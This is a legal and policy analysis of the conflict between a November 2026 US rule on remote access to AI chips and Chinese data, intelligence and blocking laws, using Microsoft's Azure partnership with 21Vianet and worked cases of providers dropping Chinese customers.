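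That was Apple's own reading of the law, but a court might disregard the contract if Apple's staff still retrieved or unlocked the files for GCBD. Whoever holds the encryption keys can read the data. Apple moved the keys for Chinese accounts to China but told the Times that it still controlled them. Security experts consulted by the Times doubted that Apple could keep the Chinese government out of data centers run by Chinese state employees.

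Apple seems to have kept more technical control than Microsoft says it did. Apple makes the phones, writes their software and issues the updates, so by its own account it could hold the keys to data it did not legally own. If Microsoft's description of Azure is accurate, 21Vianet has both legal and day-to-day control of its customers' data.

### Separation works in both directions

A local operator protects the foreign firm from some of the host state's demands. When Chinese authorities want a customer's records, they can go to 21Vianet, which must help them under Chinese law. Microsoft does not have the records, so it cannot hand them over. But officials can still put pressure on Microsoft through its employees and other business in China.

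The same separation makes Microsoft a poor enforcer for the United States. Suppose BIS suspects that a Shenzhen company is training a military model on Azure in China and asks Microsoft for the company's name, its owners and the number of chips it rents. Microsoft can pass the request to 21Vianet, which holds that information, but 21Vianet has its own duties under Chinese law and no obvious commercial reason to answer. If BIS then wants the account closed, Microsoft has to ask 21Vianet to do it.

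Microsoft may keep some control through the licence contract. It could have the right to audit 21Vianet, receive reports on large customers or veto some sales. Yang reports that the companies did not disclose the details of their 2018 extension, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft has these rights. BIS could ask Microsoft for the contract, and should do so before it writes a rule that assumes Microsoft can act.

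For now, the lack of control does limited harm to Washington, because the V100 is a poor chip for training a leading model. That would change if 21Vianet obtained large numbers of H200s. Washington would then rely on a Chinese company in China to carry out the customer checks that the US licence requires.

### The levers that remain

Microsoft still writes Azure's software, so it could stop sending updates. Azure in China would keep running on the installed version, but over the following months it would accumulate unrepaired security flaws and miss new features. This would harm every customer, including Chinese manufacturers such as Haier and BYD that have no connection to the suspected misuse. Withdrawing Microsoft's support engineers would work faster in an emergency, but it would also affect innocent customers.

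Ending the technology licence would take away 21Vianet's right to run Azure, but not necessarily its ability to do so. The software on 21Vianet's servers would keep working unless it needed regular approval from Microsoft, such as a renewed digital certificate. If no such approval was needed, Microsoft would have to go to a court or an arbitrator, which could take years. Withholding an approval would shut down the whole service quickly, but stopping one customer this way would mean cutting off all of them, more than 100,000 businesses on 21Vianet's 2018 figures.

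Cutting off the supply of parts is the slowest way to exert control over a cloud service. Data center hardware can remain useful long after a seller stops delivering it, and the V100 machines in northern China will be running about ten years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Stopping new deliveries limits how far a service can grow and eventually makes repairs difficult. Washington could go further by putting 21Vianet on the Entity List. It could do so without Microsoft's agreement, but it couldn't limit the damage to a particular customer.

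Contract renewal offers Microsoft the best chance of precise control over individual customers, which the other levers don't provide. Before signing again, Microsoft could ask 21Vianet to trace the owners of its largest customers, cap the chips that each can rent and suspend anyone who refuses to be checked. But Microsoft would have to wait for the current contract to expire, and 21Vianet could accept only terms that Chinese law allows.

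Microsoft's bargaining position is hard to judge. China provided just 1.5% of its global revenue, the company said in 2024, so losing the Azure partnership would have little effect on its total revenue. Some of its executives wanted to leave China altogether in 2023, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026). But people familiar with the decision said Microsoft stayed because it earned good money serving the overseas operations of Chinese companies such as ByteDance and wanted access to Chinese engineers.

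A dispute over 21Vianet's contract could endanger both. If Microsoft ended the contract, 21Vianet's customers would probably move to Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent, which have no American licensor for Washington to call on.

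## Listing what Chinese data and security law demands

Any new terms between Microsoft and 21Vianet would have to comply with two kinds of duty under Chinese law. 21Vianet must help Chinese police and security agencies when they ask for data or technical support. It must also withhold data from foreign courts and law enforcement bodies unless the Chinese government approves. These duties also apply to Microsoft's own offices in China, but mostly not to its headquarters in the United States.

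### Helping the police and state security

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the legislature amended it for the first time in October 2025, raising fines and extending the law's reach abroad from 1 January 2026. Article 30 requires "network operators" to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation of the amended text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

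A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. That includes 21Vianet and Microsoft's Beijing office, which has its own network. The law does not define technical support, but police could plausibly ask a cloud company to copy a customer's disk or identify who was using a particular network address. Network operators must keep their logs for at least six months, so some of the evidence will exist when the police ask.

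Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires the organisations concerned to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. "Data" means any record of information in any form, so the duty covers 21Vianet's invoices as well as its customers' files. The agency must complete "strict approval formalities", but the article doesn't require a court order.

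A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $7,400 to $74,000. The manager responsible may have to pay up to 100,000 yuan. The Cybersecurity Law sets no fine of its own for breaking Article 30.

The Cybersecurity Law also limits Microsoft's ability to pressure 21Vianet by stopping updates. Under Article 24, a company that provides network products or services may not stop security maintenance before the agreed period ends. If it does and refuses to resume, regulators can fine it up to 500,000 yuan. Microsoft could still withhold new features, or stop security updates when the contract expires.

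Article 77 of the law covers foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity, and lets the authorities freeze their assets if the consequences are severe. Microsoft could argue that it supplies its software from the United States, outside the law's territory, but leaving more than 100,000 businesses with unpatched security flaws might still fall under the article.

### The dispute over the National Intelligence Law

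Three articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) are relevant to cloud providers. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary" support. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of people and organisations.

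The US government reads this as a general power to compel help. In *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which advises American companies on foreign spying, warned that the law creates "affirmative" duties for Chinese and foreign companies to give Chinese intelligence agencies access. It also warned that the law may force the Chinese employees of American firms to help. The document is a two-page awareness notice and, by its own account, not legal analysis.

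Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, makes a fuller case for the broad reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). He points out that the law gives no one a right to refuse. People who "obstruct" intelligence work face up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution, but the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help. It doesn't define "intelligence" either, and it ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes the economy, technology and culture. A company may complain about an abuse of power, but Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand while someone reviews it.

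The Chinese government rejects this reading. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang told reporters that asking companies to spy on other countries was inconsistent with Chinese law. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, has argued that the law permits only defensive intelligence work. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, made the most detailed textual case in 2024. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. The law punishes obstruction but sets no penalty for failing to assist, and "in accordance with the law" may incorporate limits from other statutes, such as the privacy law. Daum also relied on Article 11, under which agencies should collect intelligence on conduct that involves foreign organisations or people and endangers China's security or interests.

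The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. A draft of May 2017 listed enterprises among those who had to help, but the final text mentions only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thought the drafters had softened the law but doubted that foreign businesses would gain much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, interprets the change as a deliberate choice of a word broad enough to cover every kind of organisation.

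Neither Tanner nor Carlsson cites a court ruling on a company's refusal of a request. Carlsson thinks the law's wording matters less than the party-state's power, which made such requests hard to refuse long before 2017. Daum also accepts that a company could hardly resist a direct request from the security services. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the law means than about what would happen in practice.

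The dispute changes little for Azure in China. Its operator, 21Vianet, is a Chinese company that keeps its records in China, and Article 35 of the Data Security Law already requires it to hand them over to the authorities.

The dispute matters more for the Azure regions that Microsoft runs outside China. Carlsson concludes that the intelligence law covers foreign companies' operations in China but not their foreign parents. It also covers Chinese citizens wherever they live. Suppose BIS is investigating a Chinese customer of Azure in Singapore, and a state security officer asks a Chinese engineer in Microsoft's Beijing office to find out what BIS wants to know. Under the broad reading, the engineer must help and must not tell Microsoft. The narrow reading may not protect the engineer either, because a foreign government's attempt to cut off a Chinese company arguably falls within Article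 11. Microsoft can best protect itself with technical controls that keep staff in China from accessing records of the investigation.

### Looking into a customer's owners

American rules require providers to trace a customer's owners, and in China this work can be dangerous. A 2023 amendment to the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to any documents or data related to national security interests. NCSC notes that the law doesn't define this term. Carlsson expects companies to become reluctant to do thorough background checks because they can't predict what a check will turn up. She adds that the authorities have detained several foreigners working in China.

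Looking up a customer's parent company in a public register is ordinary business, but finding out for an American agency whether that parent supplies the Chinese army is much riskier.

### The bar on giving data to foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign "judicial or law enforcement body" without approval from the Chinese authorities. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), an alert from an American law firm, the ban covers multinational companies with operations in China. The article doesn't stop a company from collecting or keeping the data.

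Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, places the same restriction on personal information, meaning information about identifiable people. The kind of customer file BIS wants would usually fall under both laws. The customer's company name and the number of chips it rents are data, while the names and telephone numbers of its account manager and individual shareholders are also personal information.

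Some American judges have avoided the privacy law's restrictions by relying on Article 13, which lets a company handle personal information without consent when it has a statutory duty to do so. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a magistrate judge held that this included duties under foreign law, and another court agreed in 2023. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that both courts were mistaken, because Article 13 removes the need for the individual's consent, while Article 41 separately requires the government's approval. The text of the law better supports the blog's reading. In any case, an American ruling would not stop a Chinese regulator from fining the company.

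China has a procedure for approving some foreign requests. The Justice Ministry explained in 2023 that a foreign court seeking evidence should send its request to the ministry under a treaty, or to the Foreign Ministry if no treaty applies. If officials approve, a Chinese court gathers the evidence. The main treaty between China and the United States, the Hague Evidence Convention, covers requests from judicial authorities in civil and commercial cases, so it doesn't suit an export control office that wants regular reports on customers. BIS would probably need a special arrangement with Beijing, which has little reason to help enforce a rule aimed at Chinese companies.

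### Whether BIS is a law enforcement body

The Data Security Law does not define "law enforcement body". BIS's Office of Export Enforcement would fit almost any definition, since its agents can make arrests. But BIS also has licensing officers, who decide what companies may export. A provider could argue that a list of remote users attached to a licence application goes to a regulator and has nothing to do with an investigation. The opening of Article 36 gives this argument some support, because it deals with foreign requests for data and with treaties, the usual means of legal assistance between states.

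Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, read the article more strictly. An earlier draft of the article applied only when a foreign authority had requested the data, but the legislature deleted that condition. The firm concluded that a company needs approval even to volunteer data, and that this could extend to financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). BIS, like the SEC, writes rules, receives routine filings and punishes violations, so if a filing with the SEC needs approval, a customer report to BIS would too.

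Chinese companies listed in New York have nevertheless kept filing their accounts with the SEC since 2021. Chinese officials may not apply the strictest reading to routine filings, or they may welcome these filings because they help Chinese companies raise money. They would have no such reason to welcome a report that helps BIS deny Chinese companies computing power. Until Beijing rules on this, 21Vianet's lawyers would be prudent to assume that the strictest reading applies to reports to BIS.

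### Sending the report to headquarters first

A provider might try to avoid Article 36 by reporting in two steps. Suppose 21Vianet sends Microsoft a monthly table of its 50 largest customers, their owners and the chips they rent, and Microsoft's head office forwards the table to BIS. 21Vianet has then given data only to a business partner, while BIS has received a copy stored in the United States from a head office that is not an organisation in China.

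Some American courts have accepted similar reasoning, finding that Article 36 didn't apply to evidence in a lawsuit because the opposing party, not the court, had asked for it. The Transnational Litigation Blog calls this argument weak, since parties usually seek evidence to show it to the court. A Chinese official could make the same objection about the table if Microsoft had asked for it only because BIS wanted it.

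Microsoft would have a better defence if it had already been receiving the table for years to calculate its licence fee when BIS demanded it. Even then, the Data Security Law covers data handling outside China that harms the country's national security or public interests. Chinese officials could also pressure Microsoft's subsidiaries in China, whatever the head office's legal position.

The two-step route also depends on 21Vianet's willingness to send the table. A multinational can order a subsidiary to report to headquarters, but 21Vianet is a separate company. The Cybersecurity Law requires 21Vianet to keep its users' information strictly secret. Its contracts could ask customers to consent to the reports, but that consent wouldn't replace the approval that Article 36 requires.

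### Moving data out of China

Even if Article 36 does not apply to the first step, the table still has to leave China lawfully. Chen (2025) notes in the lawyers' guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the limits on sending data abroad also apply to a company's internal investigations. Hong Kong counts as abroad for this purpose, although BIS treats it as part of China.

Chambers' *The Dior Case* describes three lawful routes for data exports above certain thresholds. A company can pass a security assessment by China's internet regulator, sign a standard contract with the recipient abroad, or obtain a certificate for its handling of personal information.

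In March 2024, China waived its personal data export procedures for most companies that send the ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year, so a company exporting a list of 50 business customers might not have to follow any of them. The exemption doesn't cover operators of "critical information infrastructure", meaning systems whose failure could seriously endanger national security or public welfare. These operators must pass a government security assessment before exporting personal information collected in China. The government tells companies when it places them in this category, and a large cloud operator is an obvious candidate.

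The exemption doesn't cover "important data" either. Microsoft advises customers that most everyday business data probably falls outside this category, but its guidance dates from January 2023 and relies on a draft definition. A list of Chinese AI developers and the computing power they rent is more sensitive than everyday business data. Ministries and local governments draw up the catalogues of important data, so they could add such lists if American demands for them became common.

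Chinese authorities enforce the data export rules. In September 2025, police fined Dior's Shanghai subsidiary for sending data overseas without a security screening or separate consent from the people concerned. The police didn't need to show that any foreign government had received the data. They could therefore punish a provider for the first step of a two-step report without deciding whether BIS is a law enforcement body.

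### What a violation costs

The fines below are the highest that each law allows for a company. Several of them apply only in serious cases.

| Violation | Largest fine | Can the company lose its licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a data request from police or state security | 500,000 yuan ($74,000) | Not under this provision |
| Ending security maintenance early | 500,000 yuan ($74,000) | Not under this provision |
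| Giving data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval | 5 million yuan ($735,000) | Yes |
| Unlawfully sending important data abroad | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | Yes |
| Breaking the Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover | Yes |

The Data Security Law's maximum fine for an unapproved disclosure to a foreign authority is ten times its maximum for refusing to help a Chinese one. The individuals responsible for the disclosure can also be fined up to 500,000 yuan each.

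According to a summary of the mainland law by PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the largest fine depends on a company's turnover. The law does not specify whether turnover means sales in China or worldwide. Microsoft earns about 1.5% of its revenue in China, so using worldwide sales would make its maximum fine about 67 times larger. For 21Vianet, losing its licence would be worse than most of these fines.

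These penalties concern data and assistance. A provider that refuses or drops a customer to comply with American rules may also face penalties under separate Chinese measures, including Decrees 834 and 835.

### The European Union's limit on foreign demands

European law also restricts what companies may give to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision ordering a company to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Because Article 48 explicitly applies to decisions by administrative authorities, it clearly covers an order from BIS, whereas the Chinese wording is ambiguous on this point.

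The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains Article 48 in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2024), finalised in June 2025. A foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal ground for sending the data, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025). If BIS ordered Microsoft to name the people behind an Azure account in Frankfurt, Microsoft would need another basis in European law to comply.

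The European rule is narrower than the Chinese one. Article 48 applies only to personal data, and it lets a company use the regulation's other grounds for transferring that data. If Microsoft told BIS that a German company rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt, Article 48 would not apply as long as the report named no individuals. 21Vianet would probably need the Chinese government's approval to send BIS the same kind of report about a customer in Shanghai.

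## Checking whether China penalises compliance with US restrictions

A provider that withholds its customer records from BIS can still face penalties in China, because the November 2026 rule may also require it to drop the customer. China penalises that kind of compliance under a separate set of laws, which it began introducing in 2020.

A blocking law forbids or penalises compliance with another state's restrictions, which raises the cost of obeying them. Suppose the United States will fine a bank $10 million for serving a Chinese refinery whose business is worth $1 million to the bank. The bank drops the refinery. If China adds a $15 million penalty for dropping it, obeying the US restriction costs the bank $16 million and defying it costs $10 million. The penalty deters the bank only if China can collect it, so a bank with no property, staff or customers in China can ignore it.

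China's blocking laws, like the EU's 1996 blocking statute, also let customers who are dropped because of a foreign measure sue for their losses, and let companies apply for permission to comply with the measure.

### How China built its blocking laws

MOFCOM created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020 for foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese firms or discriminate against them. Its blocking rules followed on 9 January 2021 and cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries, according to *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, an alert from the law firm Paul Hastings. MOFCOM can respond with a prohibition order telling the Chinese public not to recognise, enforce or comply with a named foreign measure. Violators face a warning, an instruction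 to correct their conduct, and a fine.

China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law on 10 June 2021. It covers "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, whether or not a third country is involved. Under the official text, the government can list anyone who directly or indirectly helps to make or carry out such a measure. It can also act against a listed person's spouse and close relatives, and a listed company's senior managers. Article 12 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue those who carry out such a measure.

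Once the government lists a company, it can freeze the company's property in China. The law's 2025 implementing rules define property to include intellectual property and unpaid invoices. If China listed Microsoft, officials could therefore freeze the licence fees that 21Vianet owes it.

By 22 June 2026 China had listed 153 organisations and people under this law, according to a count that the lawyer Nakagawa cites in Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly*. Nakagawa points out that these listings restricted particular foreign companies but did not block any particular foreign measure. China began blocking particular foreign measures in 2026.

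Two State Council decrees that April gave the government more tools. Decree 834 covers supply chains, and Decree 835 covers foreign states' attempts to regulate conduct outside their territory (extraterritorial jurisdiction). Both rank above MOFCOM's 2021 rules. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decrees as mainly organising and selectively extending China's existing tools.

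Decree 835 took effect on 13 April, though law firms disagree about the date. The State Council adopted the decree on 27 March, Premier Li Qiang signed it on 7 April, and the government published it on 13 April. The last article of the official text, translated by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, puts the decree into force on publication.

### How Decree 835 works

The Ministry of Justice leads the review of whether a foreign measure is improper. Any organisation can propose a measure for review, so a Chinese AI company that loses access to rented chips could start the process. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* has an English translation of all 20 articles. Under Article 6, officials are to weigh whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure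 harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. They may also consider "other relevant factors".

The November 2026 rule could be most vulnerable on the second criterion, the connection. The United States has an obvious connection to chips in Virginia, but a weaker one when a Malaysian company rents out chips in Johor to a firm from Shenzhen, because only the technology in the chips is American. Even if international law allows the US rule, Chinese officials could find it unjustified. Tang, in *From Legality to Justification*, sees this requirement that a rule be justified as well as lawful as the decree's main conceptual change.

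If officials find a measure improper, the ministry can choose whether to announce it. Once it does, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help others do so. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, reads the decree as covering organisations both inside and outside China.

By late August 2026 the ministry had made two such announcements, both against European Union investigations into foreign subsidies. The first, on 15 May, concerned Nuctech, a maker of security equipment, and the second, on 19 August, concerned the online retailer JD.com. The August announcement objected to EU demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information from China, but did not specify which demands it meant. CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the announcement did not try to stop the investigation itself. China could treat a BIS demand for customers' ownership records in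 the same way.

A Chinese citizen or organisation that needs to comply with an improper measure can apply to the ministry for an exemption. The applicant must give reasons and say exactly what it needs to do. 21Vianet could apply, and so presumably could Microsoft's subsidiaries in China, but the article provides no exemption for a foreign head office. CMS found no public example of an exemption. An exemption would probably not replace the government approval that the Data Security Law requires for giving records to foreign authorities, since Decree 835 leaves separate data security rules in place.

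The ministry can also issue a prohibition order under Article 13 against a specific company or person that has carried out the foreign measure, whereas MOFCOM's orders apply to the public. Before issuing one, officials can inspect the company's premises, copy its files, question its managers and tell it to change its conduct.

A company that violates the order can lose access to government contracts and face restrictions on trade, cross-border services and data transfers. Officials can also restrict people's travel and impose fines, for which the decree sets no maximum. For a cloud company, a restriction on data transfers could do more damage than a fine.

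Under Article 14, Chinese citizens and organisations can also sue anyone who harms their rights by carrying out an improper foreign measure or helping to carry one out. They can ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award compensation.

### What executives and advisers risk

Decree 835 also created the malicious entity list, for foreign organisations and individuals that promote or help carry out improper measures. China can deny listed people visas, cancel their work permits, freeze their assets and forbid Chinese organisations to deal with them. If Microsoft were listed and faced such a ban, 21Vianet would need special permission to renew its Azure licence. The restrictions can also extend to organisations that a listed company controls or helps to run.

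Deming Zhao and Sitao Zhu of Global Law Office expect the list to be used mostly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, and generally not against businesses (*Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering*, CTILS, 2026). However, the legal text contains no exception for businesses, and Zhao and Zhu also advise foreign companies to avoid becoming "participants" in foreign measures. CMS knew of no listings or Article 13 orders by August, so neither reading can be tested against practice.

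An executive who signs the letter dropping a Chinese customer could therefore lose the right to enter China. If China lists the company under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, its other senior managers could face the same ban. An outside lawyer who designs the customer screening might count as having helped carry out the US rule.

On 30 November the US government warned companies about six Chinese decrees, including 834 and 835. *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that executives, employees and their families could face prosecution, lawsuits, asset seizures and travel bans. The risk of prosecution is probably the smallest. The law firm Reed Smith points out that Decree 835 creates no crimes of its own, so prosecutors would have to charge an offence under existing criminal law.

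### Stopping supply under Decree 834

A provider might try to avoid Decree 835 by giving a commercial reason for dropping the customer. This is less useful under Decree 834, which covers companies' own business decisions as well as foreign government measures, as Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains. Premier Li signed Decree 834 on 31 March, and it took effect on publication on 7 April.

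Under Article 15, officials can open an investigation if a foreign organisation damages Chinese supply chains by breaking off normal transactions with Chinese companies or discriminating against them. Investigators can question the people involved and copy their documents, according to CISTEC's summary. Han Kun lists trade limits, special fees and bans on transactions among the possible countermeasures. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported that MOFCOM published procedures for these investigations in June.

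It's unclear whether renting computing power counts as part of a supply chain. The decree focuses on key sectors and core technologies, so officials could easily include AI computing. They would still have to show damage, which would be easier if a customer lost 5,000 chips in the middle of a training run than if it lost a small account it could move in a day.

Decree 834 also makes it riskier to trace a customer's owners. Article 13 lets officials act against unlawful information-gathering about supply chains in China, and the US advisory warned that they could penalise ordinary due diligence and audits.

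### The first prohibition order

MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order on 2 May 2026, more than five years after creating the power to do so. The order protected five oil refiners, the largest of them Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian. The US Treasury had put Hengli on its main sanctions list on 24 April for processing Iranian oil, and had added the other four in 2025, according to Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026). Listing cuts a company off from the dollar system and exposes foreign companies that deal with it to the risk of sanctions.

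The order barred Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising, enforcing or complying with the listing, the asset freezes or the bans on transactions. Han Kun explains that it covered sanctions on these five companies under specific US executive orders. It did not require anyone to ignore US sanctions in general or to start doing business with a refiner.

Banks received conflicting instructions. China's financial regulator advised the largest banks to review their dealings with the five refiners and pause new loans to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The regulator gave this advice verbally before 1 May and told banks not to call in existing loans, according to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners*. On 2 May, MOFCOM ordered companies to disregard the sanctions.

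A bank can follow both instructions by declining a new loan because it is risky, without formally recognising US sanctions. The effect on a refiner that needs the money would be nearly the same as if the bank had recognised them. The reports do not show whether the regulator withdrew its advice after MOFCOM's order or how closely the banks followed it.

Fortune (2026) reported that banks could keep serving the refiners in yuan, which made the payments harder for US authorities to see. Companies could also apply for an exemption if obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) warned that traders and insurers were also caught between the two legal systems, but less is publicly known about what they did. The United States temporarily lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil in June,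 which probably relieved some of the pressure before anyone had tested the order in court.

### Dropping a customer because of the November 2026 rule

Suppose a Malaysian provider rents 1,000 H100s to a Shenzhen company. The provider has no BIS licence and ends the contract in February 2027. The legal consequences in China depend on what the Chinese government has done by then.

| What China has done | May the provider drop the customer to comply with the US rule? | Main risks in China |
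|---|---|---|
| Nothing formal | Probably yes | A suit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law; an investigation under Decree 834 |
| MOFCOM has issued a prohibition order against the rule | Not if it is a Chinese company, unless it has an exemption | A fine; a suit for damages |
| The Justice Ministry has announced that the rule is improper | No, unless it has an exemption | A suit under Decree 835; the malicious entity list |
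| The Justice Ministry has issued an order to this provider | No | Trade, data and travel restrictions; fines |

Before any announcement or order, the provider probably has no duty under Decree 835 to keep the customer. On Zhao and Zhu's reading, the ban begins with the announcement, and administrative penalties begin when someone violates a prohibition order. The Chinese text, which Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) prints beside an English version, leaves some room for doubt because it states the ban in a separate sentence that does not mention an announcement. A customer could argue that the ban already applies to any improper measure. But a provider can hardly know that a measure is improper before the ministry makes a finding, so Zhao and Zhu's reading is more workable.

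The Shenzhen company could sue without waiting for the ministry, because Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law does not mention an order. It would have to persuade a court that the US rule is a discriminatory restriction. The rule singles out companies based in China and other listed countries, which helps that argument. Several Chinese courts agreed in 2026 to hear suits by Chinese companies against foreign ones under this law, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026).

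If the contract had a year left and each replacement chip cost $1 more per hour, the customer would pay about $8.8 million extra (1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $1). A Chinese court could award that much, but a Malaysian company with no assets in China might never pay. Microsoft would find it harder to ignore a judgment, because it has offices, employees and income in China.

A provider's nationality also affects which Chinese ministry would probably act. Zhao and Zhu say the 2021 rules take priority where a foreign state restricts trade between Chinese companies and third countries. A Malaysian company's contract with a Shenzhen customer fits that description, so MOFCOM would probably handle it. If the provider is Microsoft in the United States, the contract involves no third country, so Decree 835 fits better.

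A formal Chinese finding would also weaken the provider's defence under its contract. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that a foreign company might no longer be able to justify ending the relationship by citing its obligations under the foreign measure. A Chinese court might not enforce a clause that lets the provider leave when US law changes, although an arbitrator elsewhere could still do so.

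### China's response to the rule

China's commerce and foreign ministries responded on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. The commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese and foreign companies. It called for talks, but said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

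These phrases resemble the legal tests. MOFCOM's complaint about trade with other countries matches the scope of its 2021 blocking rules, and "long-arm jurisdiction" is the usual Chinese name for what Decree 835 covers. But the wording is weak evidence that the ministries were preparing for a formal order, because Chinese officials have used similar language about US sanctions for years.

By early December, neither MOFCOM nor the Justice Ministry had publicly issued an order against the rule, and the dispute had moved to the blocking laws themselves. The day after the US advisory, MOFCOM called it malicious interference and described the Chinese measures as "defensive in nature", according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). MOFCOM added that companies obeying Chinese law had nothing to worry about, but that does not help a company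 when US law requires something else.

On the day of the advisory, China also announced export controls on legged robots. There is no clear evidence that the controls were a response to the chip rule.

### Unavoidable conflict or bargaining tool?

The US government presents American companies as forced to choose between obeying US law and protecting their employees and investments from retaliation. Its advisory, quoted in China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026), said that they "should not have to choose". Stephenson Harwood concluded that the May order had turned a theoretical tension into a real conflict of laws. Decree 835 supports this view because its wording is broad enough for officials to apply it to almost any US restriction that affects a Chinese company.

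China's record so far suggests that it chooses carefully when to use these laws. MOFCOM gained the power to issue prohibition orders in January 2021 but first used it in May 2026. In between, the United States repeatedly tightened its controls on AI chips, and Nvidia and other suppliers complied, but MOFCOM did not order anyone to disregard the controls. The 2026 order protected five named companies. Ji Wenhua, a law professor who has advised MOFCOM, described it as aimed mainly at specific sanctions on particular firms, according to Fortune. The pause on bank loans suggests that even then, parts of the government were unwilling to expose the largest banks to US penalties.

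Beijing also has a practical reason to hold back from a broad order against the November 2026 rule. An order cannot supply chips, and if it forced overseas providers to choose between Nvidia hardware and their Chinese customers, many would probably choose the hardware, so those customers would lose their computing power sooner. The threat of an order may be more useful in negotiations than an order itself. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MOFCOM made its threat conditional, days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

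The record therefore suggests that China uses these laws selectively, as bargaining tools. Providers are still at risk, because officials can single out a company with a lot to lose in China, and providers cannot easily predict which one. The government also has less control over the timing of private lawsuits than over that of its own orders, although it has considerable influence over the courts. Customers will have more reason to sue after 17 February 2027, when BIS's grace period ends and providers without licences may start cutting them off.

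## Testing each duty for a conflict: three worked cases

A provider caught between US and Chinese law rarely has to disobey either completely. US rules may require it to identify a customer, keep records, report to BIS, refuse a rental and cut off a service that is already running. Chinese law may allow it to identify the customer and keep records, require approval for the report, and penalise the cut-off. Anyone judging whether a compute rule can work in a given country therefore has to test each duty separately.

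### How the test works

For each duty, the tester writes down the exact act the home state requires and which company must do it. "Give BIS a list of remote users" is specific enough, but "cooperate with BIS" is too vague. The tester then checks the act against the law of every state that could punish that company, including the state where the machines are and any other state where the company or its parent has staff, customers or money.

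Each duty gets one of three marks. A duty is free if no other state forbids or penalises the act it requires. It is curable if another state does, but the company can satisfy both states by getting an approval or using a different method. It is a direct conflict if the company cannot obey one state's law without breaking the other's.

Each mark needs a date because a host government can quickly change which mark applies. If China's Justice Ministry announced that the November 2026 rule was improper, some duties now marked free or curable would become direct conflicts the same day.

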